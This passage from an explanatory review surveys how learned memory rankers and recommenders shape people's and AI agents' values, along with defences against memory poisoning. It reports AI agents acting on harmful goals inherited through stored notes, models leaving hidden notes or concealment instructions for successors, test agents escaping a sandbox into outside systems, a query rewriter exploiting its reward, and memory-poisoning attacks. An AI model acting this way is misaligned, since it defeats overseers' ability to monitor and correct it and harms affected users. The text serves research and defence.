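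Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its choices would have had almost no value to the users as they were at the start. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement by about 30%, a reduction the paper calls slight but a company might consider large. The higher total is partly a result of the training, since the penalised recommenders were trained to raise it. More usefully, the method still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, with a total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would manipulate its users, and they caution that real people's preferences change in more complex ways.

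### Changes that people welcome

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that this kind of penalty ignores what users think of the change. For example, someone might dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them. A recipe feed that taught them to like mushrooms would help them, yet it might still be penalised. Conversely, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a test for manipulation needs people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about their own preferences, as well as their views on how a change should come about. A recommender could, for example, warn users of an expected effect and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

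They acknowledge the loophole that the recommender might change the meta-preferences first. People's meta-preferences are also hard to find out. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to them, since a person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching. It cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that working out people's preferences also takes introspection and discussion. A recommender that has only click data therefore can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

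The sources also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Recommended Selves* discusses accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how it works. On their view, telling users about a ranking rule wouldn't be enough to make the rule acceptable.

Using people's initial preferences as the standard causes another problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, the system will score best by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond that people form preferences partly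 through using technology, so no system can leave those preferences unchanged. They propose checking that people endorse the changes on reflection and limiting how much influence a system has, though someone would still have to set the limit.

### Field experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on real feeds have shown that ranking can affect people's attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others over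 the next seven days. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

According to the first version of the paper, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. But both intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it couldn't show whether the effects lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but were no longer significant in the final survey.

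Only the group that saw fewer hostile posts provides a clean test of reordering. For the group that saw more, the extension took hostile posts from other participants' feeds because it couldn't search all of X for them. This changed which posts were available as well as their order, although according to an account from Northeastern University, the researchers removed nothing and changed only the order.

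For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, these users were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't detectably change.

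Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still reflected the algorithm's earlier choices. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching off the algorithm. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may also have responded differently from the others.

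### Influence without learned manipulation

Neither experiment shows that a deployed ranker learned to change people to earn more reward later. Piccardi and colleagues chose the new ranking themselves. Gauthier and colleagues studied a deployed algorithm, which increased engagement and shifted attitudes. But it may have promoted conservative posts because they attracted immediate clicks, or because of decisions by the platform's owner. In either case, the shift in attitudes could have been a side effect.

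Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would require X to retrain its ranker in a setting where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. No outsider can do this, and even a platform would need a realistic simulation of its users. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. In the 2023 talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll treated whether real systems would act on their incentives as a separate question. Another simulation, in Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), rewarded recommenders directly for shifting users' beliefs, but Sparr explicitly doesn't claim that platforms are doing this.

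The *Science* experiment offers a small reason for doubt. Attitudes changed without a significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so a ranker trained on engagement would have had little to learn from those shifts. However, the study may have been too small to detect a difference that would matter to a platform with millions of users, and a week may be too short for such a difference to develop.

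### From a person's feed to an agent's memory

The argument about far-sighted rankers assumes that what a reader sees today still affects the reader tomorrow. But an agent's weights, unlike a person's brain, stay the same between sessions. If the purchasing agent writes no new records, reading about a praised shortcut today has no effect on how it handles tomorrow's order. Each of the ranker's choices then affects only that session's reward, so a far-sighted ranker has no reason to choose differently from a short-sighted one.

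The incentive returns if the agent saves notes about its work. Suppose the ranker earns a point for every order the agent completes. Showing the agent a story about skipping a safety check might slow today's order, because the agent stops to consider the story, but it might also lead the agent to save the note "Skipping the check worked". If that note speeds up later orders, the ranker has gained by changing the agent's stored memories, much as the feed gained by changing its user. The results on hidden incentives therefore apply mainly to agents that write their own memories, as many now do.

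Training a ranker only on immediate results protects an agent less than it protects a person. Changing a person's tastes usually takes time, so this training gives the ranker little reward for doing it. But a record can change an agent's next action, and the ranker may be rewarded for that action. If showing the record of the praised shortcut makes today's order more likely to go through, even a ranker trained only on today's result will learn to show it.

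Researchers can test an agent much more thoroughly than a person, because a ranking intervention lets them try two rankers on the same agent. They don't need a learned model to predict its reactions, whereas Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used one to predict users' reactions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison also becomes practical. One ranker would train on an agent that keeps its new notes, and another on an agent whose store the researchers restore after every task, so that the ranker's choices can't affect later tasks. If the two consistently select different records for the same request and store, the first has learned to use its influence over the store. Researchers would need to train each ranker several times to rule out chance. The difference could also be harmless, for example if the first ranker had learned to show records that help the agent write accurate notes.

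A random selection of records would be an easy baseline to run, but not necessarily a good standard of conduct, because the agent may miss a record it needs, such as a safety certificate. For people, the standard depends on what they want to become. A company can instead state that its purchasing agent should put safety before price, then test whether a ranker makes the agent depart from this. That avoids much of the difficulty about meta-preferences, although the company and the people its purchases affect may disagree about the right priorities.

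An agent may also be less able than a person to resist a ranker's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. They can do this only if they know that a system is choosing for them. Even people who know may not notice a change in the ranking. In the *Science* experiment, 74.2% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. An agent may receive a few records with no indication that a ranker chose them or that others exist. A person can scroll further or leave the platform, but an agent can check for other records only if its developer has given it a search tool or another way to do so.

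The effect sizes from the field experiments don't carry over to agents. A two-degree change in people's feelings about a political party can't be used to estimate how often an agent would skip a safety check, and the experiments on agents' memories have found much larger changes in behaviour. The lasting effect of X's algorithm is a more useful comparison. The accounts a person follows, like an agent's memory store, preserve the results of earlier rankings. If a company discovered that its ranker had favoured shortcuts and restored the old settings, the notes the agent had written in the meantime would still be there. The company could test whether those notes mattered by running the agent under the old settings with and without them.

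## Rankers trained on results, and agents that manage their own memory

A rule that adds up recency, importance and relevance changes only when someone edits it. Some newer rankers adjust themselves by recording how well the agent did after reading each memory and favouring the memories that came before good results. Such a ranker is an optimiser, because it adjusts its selections to raise a measured score. That score is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the developer wants. If the score leaves out something important, such as whether a part was safe, the ranker adjusts without taking it into account.

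### Ranking by learned usefulness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a number Q to every record, which estimates how useful the record has been. Retrieval then has two stages. The first keeps up to five or ten records whose original requests closely resemble the new one. The second ranks these candidates by

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness

and gives the model the top three or five. Both quantities are on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average of the candidates and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

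Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing between two records. Record A, about the certificate check that avoided a recall, has a similarity of 1.0 and a usefulness of −0.5. Record B, about the cheap order that was praised, has a similarity of 0.2 and a usefulness of 1.2. A scores 1 − 1.5λ and B scores 0.2 + λ, so B ranks above A when λ is greater than 0.32.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
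|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | B |

Zhang and colleagues set λ at 0.5, which worked best of the five values they tested on operating-system tasks. At that setting, the agent reads the record of the cheap order first, even though the other record fits the request much better.

After each task, the system updates every record that the model was shown:

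Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward for the task, between −1 and 1, and α is 0.3. A new record starts with Q at 0, and each use closes 30% of the gap between Q and the latest reward. The language model never changes. Averaged over five sets of tasks, the agent solved 77.2% in the last of ten rounds, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system and 63.1% without memory. The learned values also predicted success, which rose from 21.5% for the lowest group of values to 88.1% for the highest.

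Zhang and colleagues prove that Q approaches the average reward that follows from using a record, as long as the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. The proof holds for any reward the developer supplies, so the ranker learns a faulty reward as accurately as a sound one.

### When the measure of success is wrong

Suppose the purchasing agent earns a reward of 1 if an order goes through the same day and −1 if it doesn't. After reading record B, the agent skips the certificate and finishes 95% of orders the same day, for an average reward of 0.90. After reading record A, it checks the certificate and finishes 60%, for an average of 0.20. Once the system has used each record ten times, Q is about 0.87 for B and 0.19 for A, and neither value reflects whether a part fails six months later.

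Counting the failures might not help much. If one unchecked part in 50 fails and the company scores each failure as −1, B's average reward drops only from 0.90 to 0.86. Under this scoring, a recall counts the same as a late order, since both receive the lowest reward. The company could score late orders less harshly, but someone would have to decide how many late orders are as bad as one recall.

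The mistake also tends to persist. The system updates only the records it shows, so once A is no longer shown to the model, its value stays the same even if later evidence favours it. The agent also writes a new record after each task, and many of these will describe further orders that skipped the check. The experiments on copied shortcuts found that agents often repeat highly rated shortcuts they read about in records. Zhang and colleagues warn that a checker that wrongly reports success could cause "reward hacking", in which bad patterns gain high values and spread, but they report no case of it.

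The error rate of a success signal depends on who supplies it. Outside the laboratory, agents often have no answer key, so they grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

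A ranker that uses these grades will show the model more wrong records. In one of the paper's formulas, the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the record's score and a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. In a store with 90 correct records and 10 wrong ones, with T at 0.5, wrong records make up 1.5% of retrievals if every correct record scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0. If the agent scores 54% of the wrong ones as 1, their share rises to 6.3%.

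A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku's records, its grades had a correlation of only 0.29 with the truth, and its errors still tended to match Haiku's. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached a correlation of 0.76. *Verifiable Memory* (2026), a paper on a model trained to manage memory, similarly warns that learned scores may inherit the errors of whatever produced them.

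Still, a flawed measure can be better than none. In a test on database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues found that an agent got 52.4% right without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Lowering the grades of suspicious records raised accuracy to 56.9%. All of these results are about whether answers were correct, so they show that rankers can inherit a bad measure but not that this changes an agent's priorities.

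### Training the search itself

In MemRL a person chooses λ. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, train a small controller to choose it afresh for each task. Their system links similar records in a network, and the controller picks two numbers from 0 to 100. One sets how far the search spreads from the closest matches to their neighbours, and the other sets the weight on past usefulness. A fixed language model then attempts the task twice, with the retrieved records and without them, and the controller's reward is

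r = s_with − s_without + η · s_with

where s is the task score. The first two terms measure how much better the model did with the records. The last gives extra credit for a high score, with a weight η that the developer chooses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to raise this reward.

Suppose η is 0.5 and each task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Records get a reward of 1.5 if they turn a failure into a success, and −1 if they turn a success into a failure. If the model succeeds with or without the records, they still get 0.5. Every record in the set receives the same reward, so a useless or harmful one can gain from being retrieved alongside a good one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their formula corrects one weakness of MemRL's by giving a bonus to records the system has seldom tried. Record A would therefore be tried again from time to time, though it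 would lose again under a reward for speed.

The system scored 4.5% to 21.4% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competitor across question answering, mathematics, programming and tasks in simulated homes and apps. When the researchers moved the trained controller and its records to a different language model, the controller generally did almost as well as one trained for that model, except when the move was from a larger model to a smaller one. This is convenient for a company that often upgrades its model, but it also means that replacing the model wouldn't remove any preference for shortcuts the ranker had already learned.

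### A search component that exploited its reward

The clearest documented case of a retrieval component exploiting its reward comes from video search. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a language model at TikTok that rewrites users' queries. If someone watches a video and then types a vague search, the model uses the video to guess what the person meant and writes a fuller query. Nobody can say exactly what the best rewrite is, so the engineers scored rewrites with the platform's own relevance model:

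reward = (C^1.1 / I) · (C / R)^0.05

C is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that users clicked, I is its relevance to videos they saw and ignored, and R is its relevance to random ones. A good rewrite should match the clicked videos much better than the others.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them reached the 30-token limit, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add phrases covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favoured shared words, and clicked videos usually covered more topics than ignored ones, so the padding raised C more than I. The relevance model also read only the first 30 tokens, so any text past the limit didn't lower the reward.

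The engineers added a small penalty that takes about 3% off the reward of a rewrite that reaches the limit. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalty cut the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and C rose from 0.374 to 0.394. If padding had been the best way to earn reward, reducing it should have lowered C, so the model may have settled into a habit that earned reward at first but wasn't the best strategy.

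The incident shows that a component in a real product can exploit a flaw in its reward while the main measures still look good. It isn't evidence about values, because the rewriter changed the wording of searches, and Wen and colleagues didn't find that it changed what users wanted or how any agent made decisions.

### When the operator benefits from the measure

In these cases the developers wanted a good measure and got a flawed one, but an operator with commercial aims might choose a measure that benefits the operator more than the user. TikTok's reward already gave more weight to videos with higher click rates, which Wen and colleagues justify by the videos' "economic value to the search system". Clicks partly indicate that users found what they wanted, so rewarding them benefits both the operator and users until their interests diverge.

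A shopping assistant that earns commissions would face a sharper conflict. Suppose it has two true records about a user who needs boots. One notes that a cheap pair lasted five years, and the other that the user loved an expensive pair bought for an anniversary. After reading the first, the assistant tends to recommend cheap boots, which bring an average satisfaction of 0.80 and a commission of 0.05. After reading the second, it recommends expensive ones, with a satisfaction of 0.70 and a commission of 0.40. If the operator rewards the ranker with satisfaction plus κ times commission, the records earn

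cheap pair: 0.80 + 0.05κ

anniversary pair: 0.70 + 0.40κ

The ranker learns to bring up the anniversary when κ is above about 0.29, even with no false record and no instruction to sell expensive boots. As with planted brand preferences, this may change only what the assistant believes about the user, not its priorities.

An assistant that carries advertising could have this problem even if it labelled every advert clearly, because the labels don't cover the choice of memories behind an ordinary answer. Users would have difficulty noticing, since they rarely see which records the model read. The operator could check with a ranking intervention, comparing a ranker trained with commissions in the reward to one trained without them.

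Companies that sell advertising take an interest in trained retrieval. *ExpHarness* has 13 authors, four of whom work at Meta Monetization AI. However, the experiments did not involve advertising, and the affiliation is not evidence that Meta ranks an assistant's memories by revenue.

### Three claims about a misaligned ranker

People who worry about rankers may have quite different failures in mind, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

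| Claim | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker optimises a flawed proxy | The score rises while the result people want doesn't | One documented case in video search, and inflated grades in agents' memories |
| It learns to change the agent's apparent values because that raises the proxy | The trained ranker makes the agent choose differently, and the reward explains why | Separate experiments support parts of the argument |
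| It pursues a goal of its own | It gives up reward to bring about some other outcome across many situations | None in the systems described here |

There is good reason to think rankers can optimise a flawed proxy, because that requires only a bad measure and a system that responds to it.

The claim about apparent values combines two findings from different experiments. Rankers can learn which records come before a high score, and some records make agents careless. If carelessness raised scores, a ranker would very likely learn to select those records at least sometimes. But Zhang et al. and Feng et al. measured how many tasks their agents completed, and didn't test whether the selected records changed the trade-offs the agents made while working.

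Researchers could test this with two copies of one memory store. They would train one ranker with a reward for same-day orders and the other with a reward for orders that were both prompt and checked. Then they would freeze the rankers and give the agent decisions that neither reward had covered, such as whether to tell a customer about a defect. If the agent hid more defects with the first ranker, that ranker's training would have affected more than how the agent handled certificates. If the agent only skipped certificates, it would probably just have been copying the stored orders.

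Either ranker could have this effect without accounting for later tasks, because a record can change the agent's next action. MemRL's published rule leaves later tasks out. The paper first gives a more general formula that includes a term for the value of the situation that follows, then drops that term for simplicity. Restoring it would give the ranker an incentive to influence the notes the agent writes, much as a recommender trained on long-term results has an incentive to influence its users.

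A ranker that pursues its own goal would need some way to represent that goal and act on it. MemRL's ranker keeps one number per record and adds two terms to score it, while the *ExpHarness* controller picks two settings for a search, so neither can represent much of a plan. A large language model that selects memories can represent more, especially when that model is the agent itself.

### Values that spread through an agent's own notes

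Many agents now write, search and delete their own records, so an agent in one session can deliberately influence later ones. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that this favours long-term values that more influence would help to achieve. "Memetic" means spreading by imitation or communication. Most values give an agent no particular reason to leave notes about them, but these long-term values do, because later instances of the agent can carry on the work only if they share the values.

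For example, suppose a wish to influence later instances appears in 10 of 1,000 sessions and leads to a note in half of them, while a taste for tidy formatting appears in 100 sessions and leads to a note in only one of them. The store gains five notes about influence and one about formatting, though the taste for formatting was ten times as common. If later instances read and accept the notes, the wish for influence becomes common among them.

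The essay gives the example of an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it responds in some minor way, but sometimes it writes a note to make later instances care more. The concern might eventually grow strong enough for the AI to try to take power over the developer. An audit before release could miss this, because the problem would arise from a long chain of notes that didn't exist yet, and the auditors couldn't practically simulate months of use.

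The argument holds only if later instances accept what they read. An agent that rejects notes about influence would stop them from spreading, no matter how many an earlier session had written. The Redwood Research author also called the risk speculative, knew of no clear example, and didn't know whether such values would spread through stored text, shared workspaces or further training.

### Tests of inherited goals

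In October 2026, Das, Tay and colleagues tested this directly in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, running pairs of sessions in 20 scenarios. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't yet carry out, for example because it lacked a tool. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt received an unrelated task, the notes from the first session and the missing tool. In one scenario, the first agent wanted to delete a folder holding a team's only copy of its operating instructions, but it only had permission to read, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the folder.

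Across ten models, the later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the goal outright. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only what the agent cared about and how it behaved, the average was 18%. When both sessions used an ordinary prompt, the later agent never carried out the goal.

These figures show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would occur naturally, because the researchers searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour and then measured the best ones. Some of the prompts that were supposed to contain only values also came close to suggesting the method. One described an agent that keeps "working notes on what an environment permits, because environments like this one recur", which is close to an instruction to write something down. Das and colleagues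 also created the misalignment by prompting, and a model that had acquired it in training might behave differently.

Inherited goals sometimes lasted a long time. In eight cases, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last, and most of these sessions added notes. In five cases, the goal stayed almost as effective as it was at the start. It faded in the three most harmful cases. In one, an intermediate agent added a warning that the earlier note was malicious. In another, an agent tested the note against its surroundings and flagged it as suspicious. In the third, no agent objected, but the note lost its effect as nearly 59 kilobytes of other text accumulated.

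The agent that writes a note can also matter more than the one that reads it. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on notes from its own earlier session in two of eight runs, but on notes from the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in all eight. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old memories could therefore give the new model goals that it would seldom have written down itself.

In these tests, the software loaded the whole memory every time, so no ranker selected which notes the agent saw. A variant without memory tools gives some idea of what retrieval adds. In it, many agents saved the goal in an ordinary file, which a later agent had to find and open during other work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote such files in all 20 scenarios but acted on them in only six. Finding the note was the main obstacle, so a ranker that retrieved it at the right moment would remove much of the protection.

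The experiment doesn't settle whether values that involve seeking influence spread better than others, because it didn't compare them with equally harmful values that don't. Its more harmful scenarios, which include all those about gaining power, succeeded less often than the others (48% compared with 68%). An agent with such goals may have a stronger motive to write a note, but the reader may also have stronger reasons to reject it.

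### Cases outside the prompted tests

More evidence is available now than in May 2025. Das and colleagues cite an early version of Claude Opus 4 that left hidden notes for future instances of itself. They also cite OpenAI models that wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries that replace a long context, including instructions to conceal mistakes. These cases show that models sometimes try to influence their successors without a prompt designed to make them do so. They don't show a value becoming more common over many sessions.

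In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used an internal software registry as a message board, and agents in other runs read the messages and built on them. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that this is strong evidence of cultural evolution among agents. One agent passed on its findings and a mistaken idea of how the task was scored, and a later agent reasoned that it should recruit others. But the agents shared a task from the start, so much of what spread was beliefs and methods for pursuing a goal they already had.

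Other experiments, reported in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), suggest that some models resist harmful ideas. One agent in a team of six programming agents tried to convert the others to an ideology, and the researchers checked whether the others' memory files came to promote it. Advocacy for AI welfare, which the researchers classed as benign, reached the memory files of every model they compared except DeepSeek V3.2. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". The converting agent promoted its ideology openly, which may be easier to resist than a subtle note that appears to come from the reader's own past work.

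A trained ranker could promote such a note for reasons unrelated to its message. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a useful tip about a supplier's ordering system and adds that later sessions should resist being replaced. Under MemRL's rule, the whole record gains value whenever the tip helps an order go through. As long as orders kept succeeding, the ranker would show the record more often, and agents that read it for the tip would also read the advice to resist replacement. Researchers could test this by adding such mixed notes to a store, training the ranker as usual, and counting how often the unwanted advice reached the model and changed what it did.

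## Using and guarding retrieval to keep an agent to its intended values

A company can also use retrieval to hold its purchasing agent to the right priorities. It can put a principle such as "safety comes before price" into every context, fetch detailed rules when they apply, and retrieve examples of orders the agent handled well. It also has to stop other retrieved records from counteracting these principles, rules and examples. Most published defences are designed to detect records planted by an attacker, so they protect much less against a slanted selection of true records or a ranker trained on the wrong score.

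### Retrieved examples and written principles

Researchers have found that examples in the context can partly replace training. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) used a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. For each request, the software searched 9,716 stored prompts for the most similar ones and added them to the context, along with answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The examples took up at most 3,000 tokens, with the closest matches placed nearest the request. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) then found that retrieved examples did better than a basic fixed set but worse than a fixed set carefully chosen for style.

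A later paper, *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025), reports a method that uses examples instead of training and performs about as well as fine-tuning and training on human feedback. But these studies mainly taught raw models to answer like assistants. The purchasing agent's model can already do that, and the company wants it to apply particular priorities.

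Written principles are better suited to this. In *Reflect* (2026), a model drafts an answer, reasons about it using a list of principles, and revises it, all without extra training. The method improved how well models followed the principles, including ones quite unlike those in their original training, and was especially good at reducing rare but serious violations. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) trains a model to reason this way. Each training prompt came with a random selection from a large pool of principles, so the model had to learn to apply whatever principles it received. A company could then change the principles without retraining the model.

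*MAC* (2026) points out that people can also inspect and audit rules kept outside the weights. In its system, one agent analyses errors while others propose and edit the rules. This brings back the problem of the proxy objective, because the rules can only be as good as the company's definition of an error.

A company may have too many detailed rules to show an agent all of them, so it has to fetch the ones that apply, and the agent again depends on the ranker. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a model worked through problems with the help of 100 supplied rules. When the researchers removed the correct ones, its accuracy fell sharply, often to zero. Searching in several steps didn't reliably find the right rules. It is therefore safer to show the agent a few general principles every time and fetch only the details, such as which certificate a pressure valve needs.

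The software can also retrieve examples of good conduct, such as the records of refusals that made Zhao and colleagues' agents safer but less useful. A company could reserve one or two retrieval slots for such examples so that higher-ranked memories don't displace them.

### Why a fixed principle can be outweighed

A principle that the software adds to every context doesn't compete for a slot, so no choice of ranking weights can remove it. But the model still reads it alongside the retrieved records. The persona equation gives a rough idea of what happens next. Suppose the principle lowers the log odds of the "price first" persona by a fixed amount d:

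log odds = b − d + γN^(1−α)

With the invented values used earlier (b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5), setting d = 3 raises the crossover from 16 records to 36.

| "Price first" records shown | Probability without the principle | Probability with the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 67% | 9% |
| 40 | 97% | 62% |

The principle protects an agent with 20 slots quite well but fails to protect one with 40. So if the equation applies, an operator that raises the slot limit should test the principle again.

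Real principles may be weaker or stronger than this. In Shao and colleagues' coding-agent experiment, telling the agent that its memories were only for reference restored fewer than half of the lost refusals. But in the slot-machine study, a role stated at the start held up through 50 rounds of experience. A record can also change how the agent applies a principle without opposing it, as when the agent in Herd's example decided that "people" includes some AIs.

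### Checks when a record is saved

A memory system can screen text before storing it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis checks new text for malformed data, secrets and instructions aimed at the model, and sometimes uses a language model to judge it. In one test, the screen caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. But it stopped none of 360 plain false statements, such as one giving a user 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20, because a screen can't detect a false number without access to the true one. It also rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords or keys, though most of these losses were harmless.

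In other tests, screening gave partial protection at best. *MemPoison* (2026) measured how often planted memories changed an agent's answer in the attacker's favour. Without a defence, the rate was 55% to 67% across ten agents. Cleaning the memories reduced it to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93%. Cleaning worked much better at the first of three difficulty levels, where the rate was 8%, than at the third, where it was 37%. A filter for unusual memories left an overall rate of 43%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attack that neither moderation nor cleaning stopped, because the planted reasoning looked plausible and harmless.

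A stricter policy could refuse to save certain kinds of claim. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) combine a saving policy that has three levels of strictness with a second check when the agent retrieves a record. In one of their attacks, an email falsely announces that a colleague's address has changed. An agent that never learned addresses from emails would be safe from this attack but would also miss real changes. Torres and colleagues report that their defence greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

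### Giving less weight to untrusted sources

Software usually knows where a text came from, even when it can't tell whether the text is true. Aegis labels each record with its source and uses the label in ranking. Leaving out some smaller terms, its rule is

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

Records from the user's own conversations have a trust score of 0.7, and those from sources such as web pages have a score of 0. A planted record therefore ranks above a genuine one if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 · w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. In Karunanidhi's test, the false statements' similarity scores were higher by about 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions.

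| Setting | Lead needed to win | Accuracy with false records |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | Any | 30.0% |
| Original (w_s = 0.60, w_t = 0.15) | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Stronger (w_s = 0.45, w_t = 0.35) | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The original setting had no detectable effect. The stronger one raised accuracy but left it far below the 85.0% that the system reached without the false statements.

The stronger setting also shut out genuine records from untrusted sources. In one version of Karunanidhi's test, there were no false statements, but the records needed for the answers carried the "untrusted" label. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and none of the necessary records reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model mostly replied that it didn't have the answer. A purchasing agent with this setting might never receive a supplier's email announcing a recall.

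Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many slots untrusted records can fill, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. With five slots and a limit of two, a recall notice could still get through, but false records could never fill the whole context. Records must also keep their labels when the agent rewrites them. If the agent summarises a supplier's email in its own notes, the software may label the summary as the agent's work.

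### When the user really has changed their mind

A defence that rejects every surprising claim would prevent the agent from learning. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers that a user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. Or an attacker may have put that claim in a document that the assistant retrieved.

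They prove a limit on rules that look only at a claim's source and at how long ago something last confirmed the old belief. Let δ measure how well these two features separate real changes from the most convincing fakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

share of fakes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects 20% of real changes must accept at least 50% of the best fakes. Reading more of the user's history can help, and so can asking the user, which supplies new information.

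In Hossain and colleagues' system, CAPTURE, a small model extracts each claim about the user. A second trained component then decides whether to keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular context, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. The agent can't retrieve a quarantined claim, and the system deletes it after about 14 days unless other evidence supports it. CAPTURE is set to ask at most one question per 12 interactions. It also stores lasting values, preferences tied to a project and passing goals in separate layers, and its confidence in them fades at different rates. Over nine days without confirmation, the fixed part of the decay removes about 9% of the confidence in a lasting value and 99% of the confidence in a passing goal.

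The table shows results from 480 test episodes with 96 simulated users, in percent.

| Method | Poisoning succeeded | Real changes followed | Jokes, typos and similar text saved as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent claims | 51.6 | 85.7 | 41.2 |
| Accept only the user's own messages | 20.0 | 74.1 | 19.6 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 | 8.9 |

CAPTURE did better than the source filter on all three measures. Its advantage was largest when a user pasted an attacker's text into the conversation, which made the text look like the user's own. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE and 43.6% against the filter.

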